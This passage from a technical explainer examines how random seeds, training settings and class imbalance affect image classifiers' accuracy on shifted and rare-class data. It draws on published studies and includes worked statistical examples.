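These differences may not affect accuracy on ordinary test images, since two networks can make different mistakes but the same number of them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same ID accuracy. If those models behave differently on other data, developers can't use ID accuracy to tell which ones will do well on it.

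They illustrate the idea with a simple epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so forecasters can estimate only that difference from early case counts. Suppose one forecaster estimates β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and another estimates β = 0.45 per day and D = 4 days. Both get a growth rate of 0.2 per day and fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 12%.

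### Fifty networks with the same ImageNet accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image classifiers by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image collection. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights but differed in the fine-tuning seed and in how the new weights were initialised.

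They then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that ID accuracy does not. These included ImageNet-C at its highest severity and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
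| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would differ by about 11 points. The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy cannot explain this spread, because the networks' ID scores were almost identical. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on any of these corruptions, so choosing the network with the best ID score would not have helped.

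The spread was much smaller on ObjectNet, but it was probably not due to chance. When D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the errors at random among the ResNet-50 networks, the accuracies rarely varied as much as the real ones did (p = 0.002). The same test on ordinary ImageNet images gave p = 0.203, which is consistent with the networks being equally good and differing only by chance.

### Medical images

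D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random initialisation at fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test images. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a test that allowed for this difference still indicated a larger spread (p = 0.007). Two of the networks predicted the probability of disease about equally reliably for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

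The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Across ten networks, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), but D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types. Even if no type had real excess variation, the probability of at least one result that extreme would be about 11%. They describe these results as exploratory.

The effect is much larger in tumour detection. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced a standard version of the Camelyon17 tissue images, reports results for ten networks trained with different seeds. Their accuracy averaged 98.7% on new images from the training hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 65.8% on images from a new hospital, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) interprets the variation on this dataset as severe underspecification, and reports even more variation among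 classifiers that share one frozen network and differ only in the part retrained on top of it.

A few labelled images from the new hospital might be enough to choose a good network. In the same experiments, accuracy on a random 1% of the new hospital's images had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. Images from another hospital are a poorer guide. *WILDS* used a fourth hospital for validation, and accuracy at the fifth still varied widely.

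### Uniform drops and spreads

D'Amour and colleagues use the spread between networks to distinguish two kinds of failure. In a structural failure, high ID accuracy conflicts with the behaviour developers want. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the labels, so a network that ignored it would have scored lower on similar images. Networks trained for ID accuracy should therefore all learn to use the ink, and all do badly when it is missing, with roughly the same drop in accuracy.

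In an underspecified failure, a network could do well on both ID and shifted images, but nothing in the training procedure favours the networks that do. Only some seeds produce a robust network, so scores on shifted images vary between seeds. To fix a structural failure, developers may have to change the training data or accept lower ID accuracy. An underspecified failure instead calls for an extra requirement when training or choosing the network, which need not reduce ID accuracy.

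A drop in accuracy often combines a loss shared by all the networks with one that varies by seed. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points, and a network two standard deviations above the average would still have lost about 51, so most of the drop was shared. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed probably understates underspecification, since developers also make fairly arbitrary choices of batch size, learning rate and optimizer.

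For the same reason, a uniform drop does not prove that the data caused it. All 50 networks had the same training configuration, and a setting that made them all fragile would also produce a uniform drop.

A spread across seeds also does not rule out a structural conflict between ID accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, trained tiny networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel in the corner of each image that gave away the answer. Networks of this design reach about 95% from the digits alone and can reach 100% with the pixel, so using the pixel can raise ID accuracy. Yet depending on the seed, many networks became much worse on images without the pixel, some early in training and some late, while others showed no lasting gap before training ended. Longer training might have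 made the networks more alike.

### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Some of the variation between seeds would disappear with a larger test set. Two networks with the same accuracy over the full distribution of images can still score differently on a particular sample of 10,000, because they misclassify different images. Jordan's study separates this noise from real differences in accuracy.

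The method starts with many networks trained with different seeds. For each test image i, Jordan records εᵢ, the share of networks that misclassify it. If errors on different images were independent, each network's score would resemble the result of n biased coin tosses, one for each image, and the variance between networks would be

noise variance = (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Any variance beyond this means that some networks tend to do better on many images at once. Jordan proves that the following estimate of the real variance is correct on average:

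real variance ≈ [n/(n − 1)] × (observed variance − noise variance)

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but noise alone would give 0.145, and the estimated real standard deviation was 0.033 points. Similarly, the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test set were 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Anyone who reruns training until a seed scores well is therefore mostly fitting the test images.

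The picture changes with shifted images. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated the real standard deviation on five test sets:

| Test set | Real standard deviation |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 0.03 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.07 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.18 points |
| ImageNet-R (includes many sketch-like images) | 0.18 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.26 points |

Real differences between seeds were thus five to eight times as large on the three clearly shifted sets as on the validation images, but still well below one percentage point. Camelyon17 and severe pixelation look like unusually bad cases. There was little sign that some seeds were more robust than others across test sets. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch tended to do slightly better on ImageNet-R, but for every other pair of test sets, accuracy on one accounted for less than 1% of the variation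 on the other.

Training settings can change how much accuracy varies between runs. Removing augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered average CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation. Repeated runs might therefore help distinguish missing augmentation from missing data, which a single run of each procedure could not do. This is only one comparison, and Jordan does not know why augmentation has this effect.

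### An example with ten seeds

Jordan's method needs many networks. With only ten, a developer can compare the observed spread with binomial sampling error, which depends on the average accuracy p and the number of test images n:

binomial standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a developer tests ten networks that differ only in their random seeds, each on 2,500 ordinary images and 2,500 shifted ones. The accuracies are invented and given as percentages.

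| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.9 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Shifted | 74 | 66 | 71 | 69 | 75 | 63 | 72 | 70 | 67 | 73 |

On ordinary images, the ten networks average 95% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. The binomial standard deviation expected from sampling 2,500 images is √(0.95 × 0.05/2,500), or 0.44 points, so there is no sign of real differences between the networks. On shifted images, they average 70%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 0.92 expected from sampling. If the networks were equally good, the observed standard deviation would exceed about 1.3 points only 5% of the time. Subtracting the sampling variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of roughly √(3.8² − 0.92²) = 3.7 points for the real differences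 between networks.

The ordinary scores are no use for choosing between these networks. Seed 8 has the highest ordinary score, but its accuracy on shifted images is exactly average.

The binomial formula usually overstates the noise, because all the networks are tested on the same images and classify many of them the same way. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, it overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5. A spread well above the binomial value is therefore good evidence that the networks really differ, but they may still differ when the spread is below it.

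The new hospital's test set in Camelyon17 has 85,054 images, so the binomial standard deviation of its accuracy is 0.16 points. The observed standard deviation of 4.9 points is 30 times as large. But the images come from only ten tissue slides, so some of the differences might not carry over to other slides from the same hospital.

### Claims that one model is better

Variation between seeds also matters when researchers claim that a new method beats an old one. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference and estimated the probability that the top two methods were actually tied or in the opposite order. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers. The median gap in accuracy was one percentage point, and the median test set had 500 images. They calculate that supporting a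 gap that small would require a test set at least eight times as large.

Their calculation leaves out the seed. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add it. The idea is easiest to see in their formula for segmentation, the task of outlining objects in an image:

(total standard error)² = (test-set standard error)² + δ_A² + δ_B²

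Here δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds for methods A and B. In classification, each method's reported accuracy varies at random by roughly this amount. A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the other two. If both δs are one point, even an infinite test set leaves a standard error of about 1.4 points (√2) in the difference between the methods. A one-point lead then has about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction.

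In simulations, Sanchez and colleagues found that a lead had to exceed about three points before they could be confident in it, and that one-point leads were unreliable at any test-set size. This result depends heavily on their assumption that δ is one point, a value they took from studies with test sets of 16 to 188 images. Variation measured on so few images presumably includes much of the test-set noise that Jordan's method removes, so the formula may count some noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be too high for large test sets. If δ were 0.03 points, Jordan's figure for CIFAR-10, the seed would hardly affect a one-point lead.

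The extra terms also suit only some claims. A hospital choosing between two finished networks needs to know only how accurate those two are, so other seeds are irrelevant. But a researcher who says one training method is better than another is making a claim about all the networks each method might produce. D'Amour and colleagues similarly point out that a single stress test describes one trained model rather than its architecture or learning algorithm.

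### Why one run cannot support a claim about cause

Testing one finished network on clean and foggy images needs no second seed, but comparing training settings or training sets does, because retraining brings in new random variation. The effect of changing a setting from a to a′ should therefore be an average over seeds:

effect = average error(a′, B) − average error(a, B)

Using the same seed for two runs does not remove random variation from the comparison between them. If changing one weight by a thousandth alters a network's predictions almost as much as a new seed does, changing the learning rate probably will too.

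A single pair of runs can make a good remedy look harmful. *WILDS* moved one of the new hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Across ten seeds, average accuracy rose from 71.0% (standard deviation 6.3 points) to 82.9% (standard deviation 9.8 points). If the scores are normally distributed, a developer who trained one network each way would have about a 15% chance of seeing accuracy fall. The seed could also explain part of the three-point gap between momentum SGD and Adam on PACS.

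The number of runs needed depends on the spread. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, gives a formula for the smallest difference that n runs of each method can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, it is

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √((s_A² + s_B²)/n)

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between runs. Huang trained 450 networks, 50 for each combination of three architectures and three datasets, and found standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.69 points on ordinary test images. The table applies the formula to those two values and to Camelyon17, assuming that both methods vary equally.

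| Standard deviation between runs | 3 runs of each | 10 runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 points (lowest in Huang's study) | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.69 points (highest in Huang's study) | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 4.9 points (Camelyon17, new hospital) | 11 points | 6 points |

The figures for three runs are somewhat optimistic, because the formula is an approximation that works better with more runs.

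Interactions between data and training settings are even harder to detect. Estimating one means comparing a setting's effect on good data with its effect on flawed data. This comparison uses four averages instead of two, so the smallest detectable difference is about 1.4 times as large. With Camelyon17's spread across seeds and ten runs of each combination (40 networks), an interaction would have to be almost nine percentage points to be reliably detectable.

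## How much of the accuracy lost to class imbalance can better training settings recover?

A better setting can raise the accuracy of a network trained on imbalanced data without recovering anything that the imbalance cost, because the setting might have helped just as much with balanced data. Under settings s, the cost of imbalance is

cost(s) = accuracy(balanced data, s) − accuracy(imbalanced data, s)

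and changing from poor settings to good ones recovers cost(poor) − cost(good). In the invented two-by-two table at the start, imbalance cost 22 points with poor settings and 10 with good ones, so better settings recovered 12 of the 22 points. Measuring this takes four accuracies, and studies of imbalance often leave out the two for balanced data.

### Settings that matter more under imbalance

In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) tested how ordinary training settings interact with class imbalance. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 at several imbalance ratios, with five seeds for each result.

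Batch size hardly affected a ResNet-50's accuracy on balanced CIFAR-100, but it mattered more as imbalance grew, and small batches did best. This is surprising because small batches usually contain no images from the rarest classes. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suggest that small batches limit overfitting. Another possible explanation is that imbalanced data take longer to fit, and smaller batches give more weight updates in a fixed number of epochs.

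Augmentation also had larger effects under imbalance, especially on rare classes. TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each image, worked best on balanced data. But the older AutoAugment, which uses combinations of alterations found by an automatic search, worked better when the imbalance was severe.

On balanced data, accuracy kept rising with network size, but on imbalanced data, accuracy on rare classes peaked at about 20 million weights and then fell. Across many architectures, accuracy on balanced and imbalanced CIFAR-100 had a correlation of only 0.14, so one accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. A balanced benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how well an architecture will handle rare classes.

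The architecture result may be an extreme case. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues report an imbalance ratio of 1,000, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so that ratio would leave less than one image in the smallest class. The architectures probably also had fairly similar accuracies on balanced data, and a narrow range of accuracies tends to weaken a correlation.

The effects of batch size and augmentation may also look larger than they are, because the paper reports them as percentages of the network's accuracy. Imbalanced training lowers accuracy, so the same gain in points becomes a larger percentage. For example, a gain of four points is 5% of an accuracy of 80% but 10% of an accuracy of 40%.

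### Plain training against special methods

For their main comparison, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained every method with the same tuned routine, which combined small batches, TrivialAugment, CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another), label smoothing and a moving average of the weights. Label smoothing sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100% to discourage overconfidence. They used a large network, WideResNet-28×10, for the CIFAR sets, and the test sets were balanced.

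The special methods included resampling, which shows rare images more often, and reweighting, which gives them more weight in the loss. LDAM-DRW sets larger margins for rare classes and starts reweighting late in training. MiSLAS trains in two stages and blends pairs of images.

The best combination used three other techniques. M2m turns images of common classes into artificial examples of rare ones. Joint-SSL adds a second loss that does not use the labels. SAM-A is a version of sharpness-aware minimization, which shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, measures the slope there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours flat regions of the loss landscape, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. SAM-A is meant to shift the weights further for rare classes, but the printed formula would do the opposite and may contain a mistake.

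| Method | CIFAR-10, ratio 100 | CIFAR-10, ratio 50 | CIFAR-100, ratio 100 | CIFAR-100, ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.9% | 84.2% | 47.7% | 52.5% |
| Resampling | 82.1% | 79.0% | 42.8% | 48.2% |
| Reweighting | 81.8% | 79.6% | 42.1% | 47.8% |
| LDAM-DRW | 84.9% | 82.9% | 47.2% | 53.3% |
| MiSLAS | 85.1% | 84.3% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Joint-SSL + SAM-A + M2m | 86.0% | 85.0% | 48.9% | 53.8% |

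With the tuned routine, plain training was about as good as LDAM-DRW and MiSLAS, and the best combination beat plain training by only about one point. Resampling and reweighting made the network worse. However, every method used the same settings, so some of the special methods might have done better with tuning of their own.

On CIFAR-10, plain training scored slightly lower at an imbalance ratio of 50 than at 100, although the milder imbalance leaves more images and a more even split. The same is true of ten of the eleven methods that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested. For resampling, the difference is three points, far more than the standard errors of 0.2 to 0.3. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is higher with milder imbalance, as expected. An unreported difference between the two CIFAR-10 experiments seems a more likely explanation than a real benefit from greater imbalance.

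The 84.9% is 14.5 points higher than the 70.4% that Cao and colleagues obtained from a plain ResNet-32 at the same ratio, but this difference can't be attributed to better settings recovering accuracy lost to imbalance. The newer network is also much larger, and both the larger network and the tuned routine would probably have raised accuracy on balanced CIFAR-10 too. The comparison includes no result for the tuned routine on balanced data, so we can't tell how much of the loss remains.

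Accuracy by class size suggests that much of the loss remains. On CIFAR-100, plain training with the tuned routine scored 70.5% on classes with more than 100 training images and 20.1% on classes with fewer than 20. The best combination raised accuracy on these smaller classes to only 23.9%. Some of this gap comes from the network's bias toward common classes, which adjusting its scores after training could reduce.

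Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also tested the methods on three real-world datasets. Replacing plain training with their full set of techniques raised scores from 95.1% to 96.2% on skin lesions, from 89.1% to 90.1% on retinal photographs and from 99.0% to 99.3% on satellite images. They report that a method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely correlated with its accuracy on these datasets (0.19, 0.11 and 0.03), and conclude that success on standard benchmarks may not carry over to real-world data.

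The averages published by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues seem to contradict this. For the nine methods that appear in both sets of results, the correlations are 0.83, 0.84 and 0.89. The researchers may have calculated their figures from different runs. The averages suggest that the ranking of methods largely carries over to the real-world data, though the differences between methods are smaller there.

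### Tuning weight decay

Their routine used a weight decay of 0.0002, a common choice for long-tailed CIFAR sets. Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* that this value is far too low, at least for the smaller ResNet-32 they trained on CIFAR-100-LT.

Their argument starts from the final layer, which has one list of weights θ_k for each class k. If h is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from an image, the score for class k is

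f_k = θ_k · h = ‖θ_k‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(angle between θ_k and h)

where ‖θ_k‖ is the length of θ_k. During ordinary training, the weights for common classes grow longer than those for rare ones. Suppose the features match a cat and a frog equally well, with a cosine of 0.5 for each, and ‖h‖ is 4. If the cat weights have length 2 and the frog weights length 1, the scores are 4 and 2, and softmax gives the cat a probability of 88%. Weight decay penalises long weights most heavily, so it should make the lengths more equal.

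Alshammari and colleagues first tuned only the weight decay. They then kept those features and retrained the final layer with a loss that gives more weight to rare classes, along with weight decay and an upper limit on the length of each θ_k. These are the accuracies at a ratio of 100:

| | Over 100 images | 20 to 100 images | Under 20 images | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 64.05% | 35.80% | 11.43% | 38.38% |
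| Tuned weight decay | 76.94% | 44.28% | 12.17% | 46.08% |
| Tuned, then final layer retrained | 72.60% | 51.86% | 32.63% | 53.35% |

Changing only the weight decay setting raised overall accuracy by 7.7 points, enough to beat several methods designed for imbalance. But common classes gained 12.9 points, while the rarest classes, which imbalance had harmed most, gained only 0.7. The rarest classes improved when Alshammari and colleagues retrained the final layer, but accuracy on the common classes fell by about four points.

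Their results at other ratios allow a rough estimate of how much of the cost of imbalance each step recovered. They did not train on balanced data, but a ratio of 10 can stand in for it:

| | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 57.31% | 38.38% | 18.9 points |
| Tuned weight decay | 66.03% | 46.08% | 20.0 points |
| Tuned, then final layer retrained | 68.67% | 53.35% | 15.3 points |

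By this measure, tuning weight decay recovered none of the extra loss caused by severe imbalance. It raised accuracy by 8.7 points at an imbalance ratio of 10 and by 7.7 points at a ratio of 100. As percentages of the original accuracy, however, the gains are 15% and 20%, so tuning would appear to matter more under greater imbalance. The plots for batch size and augmentation have the same measurement problem.

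Alshammari and colleagues tested a simpler correction for imbalance on networks trained with and without weight decay. They rescaled the final-layer weights for each class, without retraining. This raised accuracy by 3.6 points without weight decay (from 38.38% to 42.00%) and by 5.2 points with it (from 46.08% to 51.31%). Each remedy helped somewhat more when combined with the other, but most of its gain did not depend on the other.

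CIFAR-100-LT has no separate validation set, so Alshammari and colleagues chose their settings on the same images they used to report accuracy, which weakens their evidence. The results were similar on ImageNet-LT, which has a separate test set. Tuned weight decay raised overall accuracy from 38.0% to 48.6%, but accuracy on the rarest classes only from 12.5% to 14.2%. The full method raised accuracy on those classes to 41.5%. On iNaturalist, however, a naturally imbalanced set of 8,142 species, tuned weight decay alone raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 43.9% to 61.5%.

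The combined results also make the case for tuned plain training look weaker. The small ResNet-32 reached 53.35% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, while Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' best combination reached 48.9% with a much larger network. Tuning on the evaluation images might explain some of that gap, but probably not all.

### Do networks fail to learn rare classes, or overfit them?

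Researchers disagree about why settings matter under imbalance. Some think the network never properly learns the training images from rare classes, while others think it learns them but fails to generalise to new ones. The right remedy depends on the explanation, since longer training may fix the first problem but worsen the second.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and no regularization. The network took longer to fit the training images as imbalance grew, but it eventually fitted all of them, including those from rare classes. They conclude that the methods they compared differ in how well they generalise, rather than in how well they fit the training data.

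They also measured how tightly the features of rare training images cluster around the average for their class, since very tight clusters can be a sign of overfitting. The less accurate methods had tighter clusters, but this is weak evidence because the scores ranged only from 0.38 to 0.43, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03.

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) emphasise slow learning. They mainly wanted to explain why the Adam optimizer does so well on text, where a few words are very common and most are rare. They reproduced the effect with images to show that imbalance was the cause.

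The first image experiment combined the ten classes of MNIST digits, with about 5,000 images each, with 10,240 new classes of five images each, so about half of all the images belonged to very rare classes. The new images were copies of digits with a small barcode added to one corner, and their labels depended on both the digit and the barcode. A small network trained with gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while one trained with Adam made progress on both halves.

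To test whether the barcodes were hard to read, Kunstner and colleagues trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, where every class had five examples. Both optimizers reached a negligible error within 200 steps, so the barcoded classes were hard for gradient descent only when much larger classes were present.

A further experiment used two subsets of ImageNet with about 10,000 images each. One had ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. In the other, the number of images in the kth largest class was proportional to 1/k. A ResNet-18 learned the balanced subset about equally well with SGD and Adam, but on the imbalanced subset SGD was slower than Adam, especially on rare classes. A vision transformer gave the same result. The subsets are nearly equal in size, so SGD's slower progress on the imbalanced one cannot come from having fewer images.

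A simplified model shows why this happens. Suppose each class k has its own weight w_k, which should be zero, and a loss of w_k²/2. The training loss averages these losses in proportion to the class frequencies π_k. Gradient descent with learning rate α then gives, after t steps,

w_k(t) = (1 − απ_k)^t × w_k(0)

With α = 1, ten steps reduce the error of a class that makes up half the data to 0.1% of its original value, while a class that makes up 0.5% of the data still has 95% of its original error. A much higher learning rate would help the rare class but make training unstable for the common one. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so the factor π_k largely cancels out and rare classes learn at about the same speed as common ones.

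Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier trained on data in which all images of a class are identical. Under gradient descent, the loss for class k shrinks in proportion to 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the class's share of the training images and t is training time. A class that is 100 times rarer therefore takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient component, the speed does not depend on class frequency.

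The effect also appeared when every update used the full training set, so it does not depend on rare classes being missing from small batches. Imbalance does not always cause it, because gradient descent can fit all classes quickly if the images differ enough from one another. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss reduced SGD's disadvantage, as one would expect if imbalance was responsible. Weights proportional to 1/√π_k helped consistently, but the more extreme 1/π_k did not always help.

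The two accounts, slow learning and overfitting, are compatible because they describe different stages of training. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent eventually fits every class if it runs long enough. Slow learning is a likely cause of failure when training is short or when there are thousands of classes, most of them rare. Overfitting is more likely after hundreds of epochs on a small dataset such as CIFAR-10-LT.

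To find out which applies, a developer can check accuracy on each class's training images. Overall training accuracy can hide low accuracy on rare classes. On CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 100, the three smallest classes have 139, 83 and 50 images, together 2.2% of the total. A network could misclassify all of them and still have a training accuracy of 97.8%, although its accuracy on a balanced test set could not exceed 70%. If accuracy on rare training images is low, longer training or Adam may help. If it is close to 100% but accuracy on rare test images is low, the developer should try more regularization or better augmentation, or collect more images.

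Switching to Adam may not improve test accuracy. Kunstner and colleagues measured only training loss in their image experiments, and they warn that fitting rare classes faster may lead to overfitting. Naganuma and colleagues found that momentum SGD often did better than Adam on shifted images. If a network is trained on imbalanced classes and tested on shifted images, changing the optimizer might reduce one problem and worsen the other.

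*AutoBalance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses overfitting by using validation images to choose a loss and an augmentation policy for each class. In its simple example of two classes separated by a straight boundary, adding random variations to the training images does not move the boundary if the maximum size is the same for both classes. Larger variations for the rare class move the boundary away from it, which leaves more room for unfamiliar examples. Settings that treat every class alike may therefore miss some of the benefit of regularization. The search typically took four to five times as long as standard training.

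### Pretraining and stability between runs

Pretraining may recover more of the accuracy lost to imbalance than the other settings do. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that starting from pretrained weights helped a ResNet-50 much more on imbalanced than on balanced data, though they again measured the gains as percentages.

Bui, Yao and Wang (2026) provide better evidence in *GRAIN*, a paper on making training more stable. They trained networks on CIFAR sets with stated imbalance ratios of 100 and 50. But their long-tailed CIFAR-10 set labeled "50:1" has 36,223 images, exactly the number a ratio of 2 would give, while a ratio of 50 would give about 14,000. The set is therefore nearly balanced and can serve as the missing comparison.

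| | Ratio 100 | Ratio of about 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 without pretraining | 68.0% | 93.0% | 25.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained vision transformer | 88.5% | 96.5% | 8.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 without pretraining | 36.8% | 72.0% | 35.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained vision transformer | 69.6% | 85.5% | 16.0 points |

The pretrained network lost less than half as much accuracy on CIFAR-100 and about a third as much on CIFAR-10. The two networks also differ in architecture and size, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. The losses also include the effect of having fewer images. Pretraining is only partly a training setting, because it gives the network information from a large collection of other images. As with artificial fog, a developer could describe the improvement as either better training or more data.

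Imbalance can also make accuracy vary more from one training run to the next. In the same results, the standard deviation of the vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 across ten seeds was 1.77 points at an imbalance ratio of 100, compared with 0.44 points on the nearly balanced set. On CIFAR-100, it was 2.71 points compared with 0.48. A developer who compares settings on severely imbalanced data may therefore need many more runs than usual.

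GRAIN tries to reduce this variation by changing how the optimizer combines information from a batch. Ordinary training averages the slopes (gradients) for all the images. If some images pull a weight up and others pull it down, the average may help one group at the expense of another. GRAIN splits the batch into m groups with gradients g₁ to g_m and chooses shares αᵢ, which are non-negative and add up to one, to make the combined gradient as short as possible:

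choose α₁, …, α_m to minimise ‖α₁g₁ + … + α_m g_m‖²

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the data has two groups, with gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1). The ordinary average is (1.5, 1). A small step based on it lowers the first group's loss but raises the second's, because the dot product of (1.5, 1) and (−1, 1) is −0.5. GRAIN gives the first group a share of 0.2 and the second 0.8, so the combined gradient is (0, 1). Its dot product with each group's gradient is +1, so a small enough step lowers both losses.

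Bui and colleagues tested this on a pretrained vision transformer with ten random seeds. They used long-tailed datasets and datasets with step imbalance, in which half the classes are common and half are rare. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation at an imbalance ratio of 100.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRAIN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 88.47% ± 1.77 | 89.83% ± 0.88 |
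| CIFAR-10, step | 83.27% ± 2.13 | 85.17% ± 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 69.55% ± 2.71 | 70.59% ± 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100, step | 56.73% ± 1.58 | 60.17% ± 0.43 |

The spread between runs fell by at least half in every case. The gains in average accuracy are less certain. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the 1.0-point gain has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could be due to chance, but the 3.4-point gain on the step version is too large to be explained that way.

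The benefits were smaller for ResNets without pretraining. At an imbalance ratio of 100, average accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +1.6 points, and on CIFAR-100 the spread increased in all four comparisons. Bui and colleagues attribute the gains on imbalanced data to resolving conflicts between common and rare classes. However, GRAIN by default splits each batch without regard to class, so both groups usually contain mostly examples from common classes. The comparison with other methods also needs some caution because weight averaging, normally a fairly safe technique, scored only 39.3% on long-tailed CIFAR-10, which suggests that it was poorly configured.

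### When settings harm particular classes in balanced data

Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) show in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that augmentation and weight decay can make a network do badly on a few classes even when every class had plenty of training images. Developers normally choose these settings to maximise average accuracy, but a setting that helps most classes can badly harm others.

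In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, adding random cropping reduced accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. Random cropping trains the network on randomly chosen parts of each image. The harm can also carry over to later uses of a network. When they applied an ImageNet network to iNaturalist, random cropping during pretraining reduced accuracy on one species from 70% to 30%. Cropping could harm a class by removing a detail that identifies it, but weight decay also harmed some classes, and it doesn't alter the images.

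The barn spider example may be unusually severe. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) had earlier compared five networks trained with random cropping and five trained without it, in all 25 possible pairs. Cropping hurt barn spiders in 80% of the pairs, by an average of 7.7 points. It also caused larger and more consistent losses for other classes, including 22 points for cassette players and 21 for maillots, a type of swimsuit. In the average pair, cropping hurt 12.3% of classes, but only 17 of the 1,000 classes did worse in more than 70% of pairs. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so many of the other losses may be noise.

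Some of the consistent losses may reflect problems with the labels. For example, ImageNet has two classes for maillots, and a network can lose many points of accuracy on one by predicting the other more often. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues therefore examined the affected classes using annotations that allow several correct labels per image.

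*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) raises the same concern about augmentations that mix images, such as CutMix, which is part of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' tuned routine. A routine that raises average accuracy on imbalanced data could therefore lower accuracy on one of the rare classes, and the developer might blame the drop on the lack of images.

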